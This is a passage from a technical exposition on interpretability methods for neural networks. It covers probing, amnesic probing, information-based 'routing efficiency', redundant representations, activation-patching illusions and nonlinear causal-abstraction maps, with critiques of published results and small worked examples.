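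The paper's main example is Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of moves. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to its hidden states that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. They also found that late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board. Nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network hardly needs the board and can compute it without using it.

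The second condition is harder to test than the paper suggests. The paper takes a simple probe's success as evidence that the much more complex network can use the information too. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so it may not be able to use information that a probe can extract. In the Pythia models, for example, a linear probe could tell singular from plural subjects at a stage when the model's own linear readout could not. Showing that a particular network uses the information therefore requires an intervention, since a simple probe shows only that a network of this kind could learn to use it.

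### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the property was tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart.

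They probed the trained networks with other sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present. The probe was 82.8% accurate for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over a sentence, and 82.9% accurate for the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The results were also close for singular and plural subjects (78.8% and 79.5%) and objects (75.5% and 76.1%).

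Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. With random starting vectors, the accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. It was again nearly the same with and without mixed tenses.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to remove any influence from earlier training. The network had to report whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c did not affect the correct answer, but a probe could detect it in the hidden state considerably better than chance. Networks with smaller hidden states held less information about the c and were no less accurate on the task.

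These experiments show that a network can retain information about a property its task does not require. They don't rule out that the property affects the output, since it might shift the output slightly without changing the answer.

A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. *Representation in large language models* describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the hidden states of the language model LLaMA. The probes worked well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply when the statements were negated, in some cases to below chance. The probes had therefore probably found a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

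### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it from the hidden state should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to the language model BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest value.
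4. Pass the projected states to BERT's output layer and measure how well it still predicts words.

One round removes drift from the first section's two-unit layer. The probe computes unit 1 minus unit 2, and the projection removes that difference by replacing both activations with their average. Real networks need more rounds because a property may be readable along several directions.

Any damage to the hidden states could make the predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time before they removed any directions.

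| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest value (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
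| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information doesn't harm BERT's predictions. Removing coarse parts of speech lowers its accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 points for removing random directions. The errors also match the removed information, as Cao's condition requires. In a version of the test that hid the target words, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of", putting verbs where small grammatical words belonged.

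Elazar and colleagues found practically no rank correlation (absolute value 0.085) between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, and concluded that decodability does not indicate importance. The result for phrase boundaries supports this conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of decodability here, because always guessing the most common value scores 86% for types of name but only 11% for grammatical relations. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats this guess, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy rises to 0.77. That figure is no more reliable, since removing a property with many values also removes more directions, but it shows how much the result depends on the measure of decodability.

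Removing information about grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which left little of the hidden state to test. When the target word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, the procedure removed the entire hidden state, and the control, which removed random directions, did exactly as badly. Removing information about phrase boundaries had a small effect in that setting. For the starts of phrases, it lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random directions.

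Decodability was also a poor guide to which layers use a property. When the target word was hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech harmed performance most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could decode that information accurately only towards the last layers.

The procedure's main limitation is that it removes only what a linear probe can read. With the target word visible, Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers and probed the layers after it. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than normal, so the later layers had largely recovered the property from what remained. A small effect on the output can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the property or that later layers recovered it.

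### Available and used information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, tried to express use in bits. They gave models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and asked for the value of the first key. Let V be the correct value, H the last layer's hidden state where the model answers, and Y the model's choice from about 50 candidate words. They define

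available information = I(V;H), used information = I(V;Y),

and call the second divided by the first the routing efficiency. Y is a function of H, so by the data-processing inequality the ratio lies between 0 and 1. A low value is meant to show that the model has the answer but fails to pass it on.

With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B chose the right candidate in 25.5% of trials. On trials where the model chose a wrong candidate, a linear probe recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, against 2% by chance. With 512 tokens of filler, the model was never right, and the probe was right 39.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the hidden state often contained the right answer in a simple form when the model gave a different one.

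To turn these accuracies into information, Karim and colleagues use Fano's inequality. If M candidates are equally likely and the error rate is ε, then

I(V;Y) ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1),

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For the shorter filler, this gives at least 0.6 bits of used information out of a possible 5.6. The same formula gives 3.3 bits for the probe.

Karim and colleagues don't report a value for the ratio, and dividing these two numbers would not provide one. The first is a lower bound that covers all trials. The second, which they call a proxy, covers only trials with errors, where the candidates may not be equally likely. A lower bound also cannot show that the used information is small. They write that high error implies low used information, but the inequality guarantees only that low used information implies high error. A model that always answered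 with the word after the correct one on the candidate list would be wrong every time, yet its answers would share all 5.6 bits with the correct value. Counting how often each answer goes with each correct value would avoid the inequality, but with 800 trials and 2,500 combinations, the estimate would be biased by about 2 bits.

A deeper problem with the definition of available information is that the ratio measures only how much the output reveals about V. The prompt determines V, and by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues the last hidden state almost always determines the prompt, so I(V;H) is 5.6 bits whatever the length of the filler, even in an untrained model. The drop in the probe's accuracy from 73.9% to 39.0% shows that the answer became harder to read. It doesn't show that the answer was disappearing, though Karim and colleagues argue that available information decays with distance.

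Usable information would describe this better, but the ratio could then exceed 1. In the model's middle layer, the probe was right on only 8.3% of the errors, and later layers made the answer much easier to read.

Calling I(V;Y) "used" can also mislead, because an output can share information with a variable that doesn't affect it. Suppose that in the falling-block world, large blocks drift right in 80% of trials and small blocks drift left in 80%, and that an agent's output depends only on size. If both sizes are equally common, the output shares 0.28 bits with drift, like the unit in the first section's table. But changing a block's drift without changing its size would never change the output.

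Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, met a similar problem when looking for traces of options that a language model did not choose. If a layer encodes the chosen option, a probe may identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of small worlds in which the choice stayed the same but the continuation of the unchosen options differed, along with some other rules in the prompt. Under the strictest control, decoding was 52.1% accurate, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This shows how easily information about one variable can come from another, but not that the model ignores alternatives.

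Karim and colleagues drew the correct values at random, which makes such an accidental link less likely in their task. They also provide causal evidence, which the ratio does not. They paired each failing prompt with an easier one that had the same keys and values but different filler, then copied activations from the easier run into the failing one. Copying the output of one late attention layer restored 18% of the lost preference for the right answer in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2b-it. Copying the output of the last MLP reduced that preference further in both models, but not in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

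With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Karim and colleagues designed controls that would insert an irrelevant or wrong statement instead, but they report results only for the correct statement. The improvement therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reminders' content from that of their format.

### Redundant copies

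An intervention can miss a property that the network uses if the hidden state encodes it in more than one place. Suppose two units hold the same bit, and the network uses only the second. A probe can predict the bit perfectly from the first unit alone, and changing the hidden state along that probe's direction will then have no effect on the network's output.

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) proposes training the probe with dropout, so that it must learn to use every copy of the information. Tucker and colleagues trained a probe to tell animals from vehicles using the hidden states of a small image classifier, then adjusted the hidden state of each test image towards the right category. This raised the classifier's accuracy from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary linear probe and to 54% with dropout. The classifier therefore did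 use the distinction, and dropout made this a little easier to see. In a simulation of cars at a road junction, however, they found no significant difference between dropout rates from 0 to 0.8.

Elazar and colleagues' repeated projections are another remedy, since each new probe can detect a copy of the property that the last one missed. Both remedies can show that the network uses the property, but not which copy it uses.

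*Representation in large language models* compares redundancy to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have destroyed it. We would need a time machine to prevent each cause in turn and see whether the house still burns, but researchers can rerun a network on the same input with each copy of the information removed in turn. They may also have to remove both copies together, as with the knockouts of redundant units in the fourth section. McGrath and colleagues (2023) also found backup components in language models that become active only when another component fails, so removing even one component can trigger compensation that does not occur in normal operation.

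### Dormant pathways

The opposite error is to find a use that does not exist. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in activation patching, in which an experimenter copies part of the hidden state from one run into another. Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

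0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x.

Unit 1 holds the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Only unit 3 transmits information from the input to the output.

When x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). We then patch in the value from a run on x = 5 along the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and by 0 in unit 2, and the patch adds half of this difference, 2, to each unit. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network normally gives for x = 5, although neither unit plays any part in its normal operation.

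The patched direction carries information because of unit 1 and has an effect because of unit 2. An investigator who checked separately for information and causal influence would find both and conclude that the network uses this direction to represent x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then mentions John again and breaks off just before naming the person to whom he gives something. It should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads that use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns directions that make such swaps succeed, to find one direction in the hidden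 activations of this MLP and one in the residual stream. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

| Patched part | Preference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
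| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Replacing all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the correct answer. If the MLP supplied the signal, this replacement should have transferred it at least as well as replacing one direction. Most of the learned direction's effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues left out the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero. The residual-stream direction still had an effect of 127.5% in the corresponding test, and they consider it a faithful representation of the names' positions.

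Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they would read this as a failure to find anything. Their own studies routinely reach far higher values, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so a component that consistently removes nearly half the preference matters, and three like it could flip the answer.

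The other objection is that the test would reject unit 3 of the small network, the only unit that really carries the signal. The output depends only on activation along the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of unit 3's direction that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching x = 5 into x = 1 along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

However, their calculation doesn't correct for the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and this vector is shorter. Contrary to a footnote in the reply, the correction doesn't make the result worse. It changes the output to 5, and unit 3 passes. But the direction through units 1 and 2 then passes too, because its readable part also lies along (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, but not for the reason they give. The test can distinguish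 directions in GPT-2, because its MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one. The failed replacement of the whole layer is separate evidence.

Both sides agree that the small network can be described in more than one way. Rotating the axes of its hidden layer can make the supposedly illusory direction take the place of unit 3. Wu and colleagues conclude that the patch reveals a fact about the layer's geometry. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain two real signals that exactly cancel. Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case if the aim is to explain what happens in a normal run, because the patch works by pushing a normally inactive direction to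 unusual values.

### Maps that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search is one way to test a causal abstraction, the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. As with the carried 1 in the previous section, the investigator swaps a variable's value between two inputs and checks the output. A map matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the hidden state, and most studies allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, one can map any neural network to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions.

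The layer (5A, 0.5B) shows how a map can do this. Suppose the network outputs the sign of unit 2, which is B, and ignores unit 1. Someone claims that it computes C = A·B and then outputs A·C, which always equals B because A·A = 1. To test the claim, an investigator uses a map that reads A and C from the hidden state, replaces C with its value C′ from another input, and converts the result back into activations. The new activations are 5A and 0.5·A·C′, so the network outputs A·C′, as the claim predicts. Every such swap succeeds even though the network never multiplies these variables, because the map multiplies A by C′ when it computes the new activation for unit 2.

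A linear map could not do this, since no weighted sum of the two units gives C. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks encode their variables linearly, and a network that used a nonlinear code would fail the test. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information. They also conclude that once nonlinear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

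Powerful probes raised the same difficulty, and similar controls can help. An investigator can fit the same kind of map to an algorithm that the network is known not to run, or to an untrained network. If the swaps succeed there too, their success is no evidence for the original claim. The investigator can also intervene without the map. In the example, changing unit 1 never affects the output, so the network does not use A. This check is easy only because A has its own unit.
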